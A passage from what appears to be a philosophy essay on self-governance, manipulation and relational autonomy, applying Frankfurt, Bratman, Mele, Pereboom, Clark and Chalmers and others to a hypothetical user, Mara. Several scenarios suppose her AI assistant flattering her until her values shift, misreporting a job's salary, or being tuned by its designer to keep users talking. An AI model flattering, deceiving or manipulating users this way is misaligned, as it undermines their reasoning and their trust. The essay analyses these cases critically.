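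Velleman later described the agent's role in terms of self-understanding. In *Self to Self* (2020, first published in 2006), he holds that to act for a reason is to do what would make sense to oneself. For example, a person can go to nightclubs out of an interest in jazz because that interest would explain going. Velleman also thinks that a self-image is partly self-fulfilling, since thinking of oneself as interested in jazz can help make it true. If he is right, an assistant that keeps telling Mara she is ambitious could make her more ambitious, and accepting the job would then make sense to her.

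### Policies and principles

Michael Bratman agrees with Velleman that the standard theory does not explain self-governance, but he thinks it can be explained without a motive that nobody can disown. He appeals to "self-governing policies", which specify the desires a person will treat as reasons when she deliberates. Mara might have a policy of ignoring prestige when she chooses work. She could still enjoy prestige and feel tempted by it, but would not count it in a job's favour.

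Watson's objection to Frankfurt seems to apply here too, since a policy is one more attitude among many. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman answers that these policies have the authority to speak for a person partly because they help hold her identity together over time. Mara's policy connects the job she turned down last spring with the one she is considering now. She can still reconsider the policy and change it. For Bratman, she stands behind a motive when she has a policy of treating it as a reason, and she loses self-governance when she acts on a desire she has a policy of discounting.

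Late one evening, after a flattering conversation, Mara might wholeheartedly want her ambition to prevail. For Frankfurt, that is enough to make the ambition her own. Bratman, unlike Frankfurt, can reply that a policy she has kept for years represents her better than one evening's mood.

Christine Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) defends the bolder claim that people make themselves into unified agents by acting on principles. On this view, no finished self exists beforehand to decide which motives to stand behind. Suppose someone acts on an impulse and doesn't regard it as a reason on any other occasion. Korsgaard argues that nothing then distinguishes the person from the impulse, so we can't say that she, rather than the impulse, produced the movement. To be the cause herself, she must act on a principle she is willing to apply in similar cases unless she finds a good reason to revise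 it.

Korsgaard's example of someone who fails to act from motives he stands behind is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He enters a bookshop because a title catches his eye, then leaves for a bar with a friend before finding the book. The noise gives him a headache, so he goes home without having his beer, in too much pain to study. Each step satisfies some desire, but he finishes nothing. For Korsgaard, people stand behind a motive by making it part of a principle they can will, and they fail to do so to the extent that they let one impulse after another take over, as Jeremy does. She treats an agent's unity as a matter of degree, so a defective action is still an action.

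### Defective participation is still participation

Alfred Mele defends the causal view against Velleman by arguing that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. He also argues that a person who disowns her motive still participates in the action, but defectively. The standard theory explains what it is to act intentionally. It was never meant to explain what makes an action self-controlled, autonomous or wholehearted, so Mele thinks it is a mistake to reject it for failing to do so.

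The argument about desires is the weaker of the two. Velleman was looking for something that does the agent's job, and a part can contribute to a job that only the whole performs. No single stomach cell digests a meal, but we can still explain digestion by what the cells do.

It is harder to answer Mele's point about defective participation. The unwilling addict finds the money, chooses a route and counts his change, which would be very strange if he were not taking part. Frankfurt's essay grants that he satisfies "what is in a literal sense his own desire". Watson thinks that human beings are "only more or less free agents, typically less", so if agency required complete self-governance, there would be very little of it. These are therefore better as accounts of autonomy than of agency as such. (Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation* criticises both sides. It argues that we should reject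 the standard story and stop looking for an agent among the workings of the mind, and instead recognise her place in the world she inhabits.)

Despite Mele's reply, self-governance still matters to the link between reasoning and action. The unwilling addict's reasoning about *how* to get the drug guides every step he takes, which is enough to satisfy the "in part" in SHAPE's definition. But he also reasoned about *whether* to take it and concluded that he shouldn't, and this had no effect. In terms of the four stages, his judgment of value did not determine his intention. A gambling app designed to exploit a craving like this would leave its users able to act intentionally, but would prevent their most important reasoning, about whether to gamble, from determining what they do.

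### Influence that reaches the standard itself

All these accounts compare a person's motive with something else about her, such as her values or policies. The hardest objection is that an influence could change both. Watson raises it against Frankfurt in his introduction to *Free Will*, using the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to like the lives it assigns them. These citizens might well want to have exactly the desires that move them. Appealing to third-order desires would not help Frankfurt, since an influence that could implant a second-order desire could implant a third-order one too. Watson admits in a footnote that the objection applies just as much to his own account.

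The same is true of policies and principles. Huxley's citizens could have stable policies that favour the work they were raised to do, and could will the principle that everyone should be content with their place. Velleman's original proposal is a little more resistant to this problem, because nobody needs to install the desire to act in accordance with reasons. But what a person sees as a reason depends on her other attitudes, which can be influenced.

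Frankfurt accepts some of this. He considers a willing addict whom another person has deliberately addicted, and suggests that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment, each of whom is fully responsible for turning it on.

This is a reasonable answer about blame, since blaming a manipulator need not excuse the person he manipulated. It is less convincing about self-governance, because the two people at the switches act independently, whereas a manipulator who had produced both the addict's craving and the addict's delight would have been working both switches.

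On Bratman's account, if Mara woke up with entirely new policies, they would lack authority because they weren't connected to her past. This appeal to time helps much less with weeks of gentle praise, because people also revise their policies slowly when they learn from experience. Slow influence and ordinary maturing can take the same length of time and leave a person with the same values and policies. To tell them apart, we would need to know what caused each change, which none of these accounts addresses.

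### What the self-governance view implies for Mara

On every version of the view, Mara's self-governance is intact even though her letter was swapped. She stood behind her motives for declining the job and had no motive for accepting it. Frankfurt allows for cases like hers, in which someone unknowingly loses her freedom of action but still forms her desires and decisions as freely as before. The wrong letter goes out because of a fault that comes after her decision, so we need the causal view to explain it.

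The false salary case also passes each test. Mara wants her interest in better pay to guide her, she values a job that pays 80,000, and accepting it fits her policies and principles. If the view were extended to beliefs, a false belief planted by an assistant might not count as her own, but *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains why this extension is difficult for Frankfurt's account. It seems unpromising to say that a belief is a person's own if she wants to have it. Mara might want to believe that the salary is 80,000, but that would only make the belief look like wishful thinking.

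The accounts disagree about the shifted value and the skipped decision. The table shows what each account would require for Mara to stand behind her acceptance.

| What standing behind a motive requires | Shifted value | Skipped decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting the motive to prevail | She wants her ambition to move her | She wants the assistant's advice to move her |
| Valuing the action | She still ranks her career first in a cool moment | She judges that following the advice is the best thing to do |
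| Support from the desire to act in accordance with reasons | Her ambition gives her a reason to accept | She treats the advice as a reason |
| A self-governing policy | Her policies now give her career more weight | She has a policy of following such advice |
| A principle she can will | She would apply the same ranking to similar offers | She would follow such advice in similar cases |

After weeks of praise, Mara would probably meet most of the conditions for the shifted value, though the result is least certain on Watson's account. Watson observes that a desire can "color" what a person says she values, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. Mara could check for this by going a fortnight without the assistant and then reconsidering the offer. If she went back to preferring her evenings, the praise had affected her mood and not her values. If she still put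 her career first, she would have no reason on Watson's account to doubt the choice. Frankfurt's account doesn't require the fortnight, because it depends only on which desire she wants to be moved by when she accepts.

The accounts disagree more sharply about the skipped decision, and Frankfurt's is the most lenient. In a footnote, he mentions a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves his hero, without knowing what that desire is. Frankfurt treats this as an unusual case and doesn't pursue it, but Mara could have a similar attitude towards her assistant. She would then stand behind accepting the job without having considered whether it was a good one.

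Watson's account is stricter because Mara's own values, combined with the true salary, favour declining. If she judged that the assistant was more likely than she was to choose well, following it reflected her considered judgment about what to do. If she followed it only because it was easy, she acted against her values without noticing. For Velleman, the result depends on the ambiguity that Speaks identified. "The assistant recommended it" is a reason, so Mara meets his standard if acting for any reason is enough, but not if she had to be aiming at the best reason.

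For Bratman, it matters whether she usually defers to the assistant on questions like this or did so once because she was tired. Korsgaard would ask what principle she was acting on. She could will the principle "Follow the assistant on matters where it has better information than I do." But if she would have followed any answer, her principle was to do whatever the assistant recommended, and she could hardly will that if it next recommended giving away her savings.

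## The history view: how the motives were acquired

According to the history view, whether a person's actions are her own depends partly on how she acquired her motives, so a description of her at a single moment cannot settle the question. Two people might have the same motives and endorse them equally firmly, but if they acquired those motives differently, only one of them might govern herself. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, compares this with money. A counterfeit dollar bill may match a genuine one in every detail, but it is still counterfeit because of where it came from.

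Most philosophers in this debate write about free will and moral responsibility, meaning whether someone deserves praise or blame. A person can act intentionally and for reasons without deserving blame, so these philosophers' conclusions do not automatically apply to the link between reasoning and action.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's best-known case concerns two equally talented philosophy professors. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth has thought carefully for many years about how to live, and values many things above philosophy. She is confident that long days in the office would ruin a life she finds rich. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, but ordinary persuasion fails. Without either professor's knowledge, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, then has brainwashers give Beth the same hierarchy of values overnight and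 erase any competing values.

Beth is surprised by her new zest for philosophy and supposes that she has grown tired of her old life. She approves of her new values on critical reflection, just as Ann approves of hers. Most accounts of self-governance would therefore treat the two women alike, though Bratman could object that Beth's new policies have no connection to her past. Yet Ann's values clearly seem to be her own in a way that Beth's are not.

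*Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) sets out two conditions that Mele uses to explain the difference. A person does not hold a value autonomously if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and if, as a result, she is practically unable to shed it. These capacities include assessing and revising her values, and coming to identify with values through informed reflection. Mele makes an exception for someone who arranged the bypassing herself, and another for someone who has other values, not themselves implanted, that would support the new one.

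Being unable to shed a value is not enough on its own. A devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children, but nobody bypassed his judgment to make him care. It also doesn't matter whether the new values are better than the old. In *Manipulated Agents*, a Social Trends Institute interview about his 2019 book of the same name, Mele describes two fathers who take out huge loans for their daughters' education. George developed his parental values over many years. Manny cared little about his daughter until the night before, when alien scientists gave him values that match George's. Mele thinks George deserves credit for his decision and Manny does not.

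A motive can also fail to be autonomous even if the person acquired it in the right way. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides, after careful reflection, to make herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the desire. Weimer argues that to keep a motive autonomously, a person must be able to recognise when new information gives her reason to reconsider it, and to act on what she concludes. Suppose Martin Luther had seen reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages on which he based his reforms. If he had been unable to take this evidence in, we might doubt that he still controlled his convictions, however well he had first reasoned his way to them.

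### Learning where a motive came from

John Christman proposes a test that relies on the person's own judgment. A motive is not autonomous if she would reject it or feel alienated from it after reflecting on an accurate account of how she came to have it. Her reflection must be free of distortion, so an answer she gives in a panic or while deceiving herself does not count.

Suppose a lawyer discovers that his father secretly paid a careers adviser to steer him towards law. He might be appalled and start to see his ambition as his father's. Or he might be briefly annoyed and go back to a job he loves. His career has the same history either way, but on Christman's test, the ambition is his own only if he reacts the second way.

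Weimer objects that Christman's test has trouble with people like Beth. If she learned about the brainwashers, she would judge what they did by the values they gave her. Since those values put philosophy first, she might be grateful. Christman could answer that her reflection is distorted. But Ann reasons in the same way from the same values, so he would need to say why only Beth's reflection is distorted. The obvious answer is that Beth was brainwashed, but giving that answer makes the test depend on a condition like Mele's.

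This problem is less serious when an influence has changed only one or two of a person's values, because she can use the rest to judge that influence. The lawyer, for example, still has his own views about honesty and about how fathers should treat their sons.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give history a smaller role. They spell out guidance control, which Fischer thinks responsibility requires instead of the ability to do otherwise. A 1969 case by Frankfurt suggests that responsibility does not require that ability. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons. Black also wants Smith dead and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into shooting him if Jones wavers. Jones does not waver, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, and would score zero on the earlier measure of control, yet he seems fully responsible.

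Guidance control requires that the action come from a mechanism that is moderately responsive to reasons, and that the mechanism be the person's own. A "mechanism" here is the process that produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a reflex.

To meet the first condition, a person using the mechanism must recognise reasons in a regular and understandable pattern, and some of these must be moral reasons. In at least one possible situation, the same mechanism must also lead her to act differently because she has sufficient reason to. Fischer and Ravizza require much less for acting on reasons than for recognising them, since people often see a good reason and ignore it.

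The second condition is historical. A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, usually as she grows up. She comes to see that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. She must also base this view of herself on appropriate evidence, such as her experience of what happens when she acts.

A woman drives to work although she could cycle. Parking costs her 5 a day. She would see a charge of 20 as a reason to cycle, and a charge of 30 as a stronger one, so she recognises reasons in a sensible pattern. The pattern would make no sense if 20 counted as a reason but 30 did not. At 30 she would actually cycle. She also learned long ago that how she travels is up to her, and that her neighbours may fairly complain if she blocks their drive. She therefore has guidance control over driving to work.

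Suppose someone hides a device in her bedroom that makes her decide to drive whatever parking costs. The mechanism no longer responds to reasons, so she has lost guidance control. A subtler device might leave her able to weigh reasons but make comfort seem a little more attractive, so that she drives when parking costs 5 but would still cycle at 30. She meets the first condition, but it is hard to say whether she meets the second, because she took responsibility for her ordinary way of deciding, and deciding under the device's influence may not be the same mechanism. Critics complain that philosophers can define the mechanism to get whatever verdict they want.

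### What makes a manipulated person seem unfree

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011), Chandra Sripada suggests a simpler explanation that does not need a separate condition about history. The paper proposes that people see manipulated agents as unfree because manipulation usually corrupts the information the agents reason from and makes them act against their "deep self", the values and commitments they already had.

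Sripada tested this in two studies with a total of 360 participants. In the first, 240 people read about Bill, who thinks calmly about killing a woman called Mrs. White, kills her, and wholeheartedly endorses it afterwards. Half read that a scientist, Dr. Z, had taken Bill from an orphanage as an infant and raised him to want Mrs. White dead. The others read that a family had adopted Bill before Dr. Z could begin, and that he came to hate Mrs. White by chance. Among those who read that Bill had grown up without Dr. Z, 91% agreed that he killed of his own free will, compared with 36% of those who read that Dr. Z had raised him.

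Participants also rated whether Bill had acted on false or limited information and whether the killing conflicted with who he really was. In a statistical model, these ratings fully explained the difference in judgments about free will, with no additional effect of the manipulation itself.

In the second study, 120 people read the manipulation story with an added paragraph in which Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White, and had core values that permitted killing her. This time, 66% judged that he acted of his own free will. Average agreement that his information was corrupt was 30%, down from 63% in the first study's manipulation group, while average agreement that he was acting against his deep self hardly changed, going from 38% to 32%.

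The second study is more persuasive because judgments of freedom changed when Sripada changed the story, although he was comparing two separate studies. The statistical model is weaker evidence because someone who had already decided that Bill was unfree might for that reason agree that "the real Bill" did not want to kill. Two of the three statements about Bill's deep self also mentioned Dr. Z's influence, so they partly measured views about the manipulation itself. Even with the extra paragraph, people were less willing to call Bill free than when Dr. Z had played no part in his life.

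These are also judgments about a story, and they can't establish what freedom is. But they suggest that many people care less about who gave a person her values than about whether she could see her situation accurately.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue more generally against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Incompatibilists such as Pereboom think determinism would rule out responsibility.

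The argument compares four versions of Professor Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. Each Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. He wants to have the desire that moves him and could resist it, his reasoning responds to reasons, and he sometimes lets moral reasons guide him. Only the source of his selfish reasoning varies:

1. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know that this will lead him to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise.
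2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would reason this way in his present circumstances.
3. Plum's community trained him to reason this way before he was able to prevent or change it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing, but determinism is true, so the past and the laws of nature made his decision inevitable.

Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. The second puts decades between the intervention and the killing, but a delay does not make Plum responsible. The third replaces the programmers with a community, and the fourth removes anyone who intended the result. If none of these changes matters, Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control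 determine his decision in all four cases. If determinism is true, such factors determine everybody's decisions.

In the first case, the button's influence on Plum is not irresistible, and he still responds to his circumstances. Pereboom illustrates this with invented numbers in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*. Suppose it takes exactly 15 units of egoism to guarantee that Plum decides to kill White, and the neuroscientists supply exactly 15. If Plum had just had good news about his salary, it would have taken 16, and he would have spared White.

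Pereboom also compares the button with ordinary influences such as a disgusting smell, which can make people judge others more harshly. He concludes that the button "would not undermine Plum's agency", although it does remove his responsibility. This limits what the argument can show about the link between reasoning and action, because even if the argument succeeds, Plum still acts intentionally and for reasons in all four cases.

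### Replies to the four cases

Some philosophers accept that none of the four Plums is responsible. Pereboom concludes that people lack the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame. Robert Kane, another incompatibilist, discusses the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, which is much like Huxley's. Kane holds that its contented citizens do not have wills of their own, because free will requires people to be the original creators of their ends.

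Many compatibilists agree that Plum is not responsible in some of the cases, but find a difference between those cases and ordinary determinism. Philosophers call this a soft-line reply. In Pereboom's 2001 version, the neuroscientists in the first case produced Plum's mental states moment by moment. Several critics, including Demetriou in *The Soft-line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, objected that such a person is hardly an agent at all. In Pereboom's later version, the neuroscientists press the button only once. Fischer still thinks that Plum fails the ownership condition in the first case, though not in the second. Pereboom replies that a fan who behaves badly after hearing that the home team has lost still owns his practical reasoning, so a brief outside influence can't be enough to remove that ownership.

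*Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism* instead contrasts the manipulation in Pereboom's cases, which affects one person, Plum, with determinism, which affects everyone. The paper draws on P. F. Strawson, who held that being responsible means being an appropriate target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. We can stop holding Plum responsible and keep these attitudes towards everyone else, but if we exempted everyone, ordinary relationships would become impossible. Pereboom could imagine a world in which everyone is manipulated, but then it would be less obvious that nobody there is responsible.

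This may be a good defence of blame, but it does not help explain what happens to a manipulated person's own reasoning. An assistant that changed Mara's values by bypassing her judgment would affect her no less if it did the same to a million other users.

Hard-line replies deny that we should judge the manipulated Plum unfree. Frankfurt thought that a deliberately addicted person could be fully responsible, and he says the same of someone to whom a manipulator has given an entirely new character. McKenna defends a more cautious version in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (2014) by reasoning from the last of Pereboom's four cases back to the first. In the fourth case, Plum may be as thoughtful as anyone we know, with a conscience and a history of moral development. An open-minded person should start out undecided about whether he is responsible. If the four cases don't differ in any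 relevant way, she should be undecided about the first case too.

McKenna also warns compatibilists not to rely on soft-line replies, since an incompatibilist can usually revise the story until the manipulated person meets whatever condition was missing. Pereboom admits that his argument can't show that compatibilists with different intuitions are irrational.

The dispute over blame remains open, but the four cases create a problem for the history view. If Beth's values are not her own merely because something outside her caused them, it is hard to see how anyone's values could be their own. Defenders of the view have to explain which outside causes prevent a person's values from being their own.

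### Values that nobody chose

Nobody chooses their first values. Parents teach children to share and to tell the truth long before the children can assess the reasons, and many people can never shed these values. So it may seem unfair to say that Beth's dean took away her self-governance but that Ann's parents did not prevent hers.

The usual answer is that the dean bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values because he knew she would use it to refuse, whereas a small child has little of this ability to bypass. A decent upbringing develops it, partly by giving the child values to reason from, and she can later use it to question what her parents taught her. Indoctrination does a different harm by leaving the ability undeveloped. If two families raise their daughters in the same religion but only one punishes questions, only that family's daughter may grow up unable to consider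 leaving.

This answer seems right, but it gives history a narrower role. If indoctrination has left someone unable to question her values, we could discover this by examining her as she is now. We need her history only when she has the capacity, as Beth does, but someone bypassed it. The answer also depends on degree, since most parents discourage some questions, and Mele's condition leaves open how much of the capacity a person must have before an influence can bypass it. And it won't satisfy Pereboom, because nobody chooses to have been raised by parents who encouraged questions. Compatibilists can accept this, because they think people need the capacity to revise their values but do not need to have created it themselves.

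### What the history view implies for Mara

The history view adds little to the case of the swapped letter, because Mara acquired her wish to keep her evenings free in an ordinary way. The process that turned her refusal into an acceptance was not her own and did not respond to her reasons, so she lacked guidance control over accepting the job.

In the false salary case, nobody implanted a value in Mara, and she could quickly correct her false belief by reading the contract. Her deliberation also responds to reasons, since she would decline if the assistant's summary listed the salary as 50,000. Fischer and Ravizza treat ignorance as a separate excuse, so they need not say that she has lost control. Sripada's findings suggest that she may be less free, because participants treated corrupt information as a threat to freedom. But Dr. Z controlled what Bill learned throughout his childhood,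 while one wrong number is a much smaller corruption that spoils this decision but leaves Mara able to make the next one well.

The history view was made for cases like the shifted value, but Mele's conditions do not clearly apply here. Mara read every compliment and could have questioned any of them, so it is uncertain whether the praise bypassed her judgment or she was just not judging it carefully. If two weeks away from the assistant would restore her old priorities, she can also shed the new ones. Mele's conditions therefore fit only a deep and lasting change, although a shallow one might be enough to make her take the job.

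Christman's test is more useful here because the praise changed only one of Mara's rankings, so she can still judge that change by her other values. Suppose she learns that the assistant praises almost any ambition a user mentions. If she concludes that the compliments were worthless and that she was talked into wanting a career she doesn't care about, the motive was not her own. She might instead decide that the flattery made her notice something she had wanted for years, in which case the motive was hers. A bad history would count against her autonomy, but it would not show that she failed to act for her own reasons.

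Whether Mara's skipped decision was free depends on how she came to rely on the assistant. McKenna distinguishes acts that are free in themselves from acts that are free because of an earlier choice. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens, and he listened freely although by then he could not leave. Mara might likewise have tested the assistant's advice for months and then decided to follow it on questions like this one. Her acceptance would then be free because of that earlier decision, even though she didn't weigh the options that day.

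If Mara slid into the habit without deciding to, she has no decision to point to. As with Alice's addiction, even a carefully chosen habit can stop being hers. For it to remain hers, she would have to be able to notice that a job paying 60,000 and taking most of her evenings was a reason to think again.

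## The relational view: agency exercised through other people and tools

On the relational view, people think and act with the help of other people and things, so Mara's reliance on an assistant does not by itself count against her agency. Whether it does depends on how she relies on it. Much of the literature concerns autonomy rather than agency, but relational views of both reject the idea that people are most fully themselves when nothing outside them influences what they do. Cavalli notes in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* that the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis called this idea a "philosophical fantasy".

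### The case for dependence

The best argument for the relational view is that people could not reason without what they learn from others. A child learns from other people the language she will later use to decide whether a salary is worth giving up her evenings. They also teach her what counts as a reason, by asking why she hit her brother and rejecting some of her answers.

Adults still depend on others. A woman who believed only what she had checked for herself could not trust a timetable, so she would do less of what she intended. Some actions also need several people. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, describe a ship's crew in a storm. A sailor hauling a line may not know why the captain wants it hauled, but he can explain his work by what the crew is doing and leave the rest of the explanation to the captain. Zhang and Varshney call this "epistemic deferment", a term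 they take from the philosopher Ben Laurence. The sailor acts intentionally, and he could not bring the ship to harbour any other way.

This shows that dependence doesn't threaten agency as such, but a particular dependence may still be harmful, just as a given meal may be unsafe even though everyone needs food. Defenders of the view therefore need a way to tell good dependence from bad.

Feminist philosophers have developed much of the relational view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, they often use the term "relational autonomy" for accounts that reject an atomistic picture of the self. Some of these accounts require an autonomous person to hold certain beliefs or values. One example, from an essay in The Philosopher, is that she must have self-esteem or see herself as the equal of others.

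Such conditions lead to the "agency dilemma", which the book chapter *Answerability* discusses. If we call a woman autonomous although her circumstances severely constrain her, we seem to ignore the constraints. If we say she lacks autonomy because of them, we seem to dismiss her as an agent and disrespect what she values.

### Answering for oneself

Andrea Westlund tries to avoid both mistakes. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011), she argues that an autonomous person holds herself answerable for her commitments. When someone legitimately asks her to justify them, she feels she owes a suitable response. She need not win the argument, but she must be open to finding that she can't defend what she believed.

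The ability to argue does not by itself make a person autonomous. Westlund notes that a deeply deferential person may be able to examine objections and construct replies, but not expect herself to do so. One of Westlund's examples is the philosopher Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife", who takes pride in putting her husband's interests first. Suppose a friend asks the wife why she gave up her job. If she offers her own reasons and takes the friend's objections seriously, she can be autonomous, even if the friend dislikes her answer. But if she treats the question as one for her husband to answer, her deference undermines her autonomy.

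Overconfidence can damage autonomy as much as self-doubt can. Someone who has an argument for everything and cannot imagine that his values are mistaken is controlled by them. Most people hold some values that nobody has ever questioned, but Westlund thinks they can still be autonomous, because autonomy depends on how they would respond if somebody did question those values.

*Answerability* objects that being answerable for one's commitments may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. A woman whose husband controls her money and movements might answer thoughtfully for all her commitments and still govern very little of her life. The objection seems right about autonomy, and even more so about self-determination. It matters less for the link between reasoning and action, because her reasoning may still guide what she does with the few options she has.

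### Autonomy without independence

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory distinguishes autonomy, which means acting willingly rather than under pressure, from independence, which means not relying on other people. A teenager who asks her mother for advice because she values it depends on her mother but acts autonomously. Her brother, who refuses all help because their father would sneer at him for needing it, is independent but not autonomous.

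If the theory did not make this distinction, people could hardly satisfy its need for autonomy without frustrating its need for relatedness. However, the theory is about people's experience of authoring their own actions, and that experience, like the sense of agency, can be mistaken. A user who feels no pressure from an assistant may still poorly understand what it is doing for her.

### Delegation as an exercise of agency

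A cook who follows a recipe gives up dozens of small decisions in order to carry out his own plan. Hiring a lawyer involves handing over some of the reasoning too. Suppose a woman is buying a flat, and a bad clause in the contract would cost her 10,000. If the contract contains one, she would miss it 30 times in 100, while a lawyer who charges 500 would miss it twice. Assuming that there is such a clause, and using these invented figures, her expected costs are:

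- 0.30 × 10,000 = 3,000 if she reads the contract alone;
- (0.02 × 10,000) + 500 = 700 if she hires the lawyer.

By her own reasoning, she should leave the clauses to someone else, because refusing help to keep control would make her less likely to get what she wants. But the case for delegating depends on how accurately she judges the lawyer. If the lawyer secretly works for the seller and lets the clause through 40 times in 100, her expected cost rises to 4,500, which is more than if she had read the contract alone.

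People also delegate to keep themselves from abandoning a decision. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. A gambler might ask a casino to refuse him entry, so that the doorman turns him away when he later wants to go in. He has fewer options, but the doorman strengthens the link between the gambler's reasoning and his actions by carrying out a considered judgment that his craving would otherwise have overridden.

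In each of these examples, the person who delegates has already decided what the help is for. The cook chose the dish, the buyer wants the flat, and the gambler wants to stop. Recent work on AI makes a similar distinction. According to *The extended hollowed mind*, handing over a routine procedure or the job of retrieving facts is often a rational trade-off, but comparing a language model to a calculator is misleading when the model does the weighing and synthesis. *Doom Researching* (2026) contrasts a researcher who uses AI to convert a unit with one who uses it to decide what to think.

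The line is useful but not absolute. A patient may sensibly let a surgeon weigh the risks of two operations, but a good surgeon will ask whether the patient cares more about living longer or being able to walk, because the surgeon can't learn that from medical training. Mara's assistant may have far more information than she does about salaries and contracts, but it can't account for how much she values her evenings unless she tells it.

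### Influence that people don't mind

The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that people can often accept manipulation and deception, as well as open advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) divides her argument into two parts. First, manipulation does not undermine its target's autonomy, because it usually leaves the target to make her own choice and even relies on her doing so. Second, even people who care about governing themselves often have no rational objection to such influence. Buss calls manipulation and deception "pervasive forms of human interaction" and thinks they are often benign or even valuable.

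Her main example is romantic love. A man courting a woman may hide his nerves, tell his best stories and wait a day before answering her message. She may guess all of this and be charmed anyway. If she let him influence her only with accurate information about his merits, she would probably miss something she wanted.

Buss argues that deception does not essentially conflict with autonomy. One reply is that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, even when their values and ability to reason are intact, and that this is a loss of autonomy of some kind. Another is that the manipulation people welcome in courtship is not the wrongful kind. Martin and Strudler also reject Buss's view in *Much Ado About Truth*, and they count Korsgaard among the philosophers who object to deception on grounds of autonomy.

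Buss's second point is more persuasive, because people do reasonably give up some control for things they value more. But it concerns what they have reason to object to. An influence can weaken the link between a person's reasoning and her action even if she doesn't object to it, and whether her approval could make up for that is a separate question. Courtship is also an unusually favourable example, since both people know roughly what is going on and each can influence the other in the same way.

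### Otto's notebook and Mara's assistant

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a tool can be part of someone's thinking rather than a separate helper. They note that Tetris players rotate the falling shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the head takes about 1,000. If a process would count as thinking in the head, they see no good reason to deny that it is thinking when part of it happens outside.

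In their best-known example, Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and does the same. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

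Not everything a person can look up is part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers identify four features of Otto's case:

1. he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant;
2. he can get at the information easily;
3. he automatically endorses what he finds there;
4. he consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They think the first three clearly matter and are less sure about the fourth.

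A chatbot on Mara's phone could easily have the first two features, but the third, automatic endorsement, is a problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically endorse what a language model tells them, so for a careful user, a model is something to consult rather than an extension of her mind. Oddly, this means the assistant would be closer to counting as part of Mara's mind if she used it carelessly. That is less odd given that Clark and Chalmers are describing when something works as a belief, not when people are wise to rely on it.

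The fourth condition matters most if the assistant has aims that its designer chose. Suppose the designer tuned it to keep users talking or to favour certain employers. Mara could still consult it constantly, reach it at once and believe whatever it told her, so the first three conditions do not exclude such an assistant, perhaps because Otto's notebook has no aims of its own. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had tampered with, but leave the question open. Under the fourth condition, he would not. A fresh recommendation to Mara also fails that condition, because she has never considered it before and the designer's choices helped to produce it. A list of priorities that she dictated to the assistant last month and that it returned unchanged could pass all four.

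This is a good reason to keep the fourth condition. Without it, a company could put a belief into Mara's mind by changing its software overnight, and the belief would count as hers as soon as she relied on it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the term "AI extenders", from work by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, for systems that add to a person's abilities without requiring her to automatically endorse their output. Unlike notebooks, these systems adapt to the user, so she risks losing the ability they extend, becoming dependent on them, or being manipulated through them. Clark is more hopeful, arguing in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that building "hybrid thinking systems" is basic to human nature. But he also recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* describes as critical practices for deciding what to let into one's thinking.

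If a tool becomes part of how someone thinks, whoever controls it bears more responsibility. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies a weaker version to chatbots, arguing that even if a system only supports someone's reasoning, disrupting it requires a justification proportionate to what the person loses.

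### What daily users say they gain

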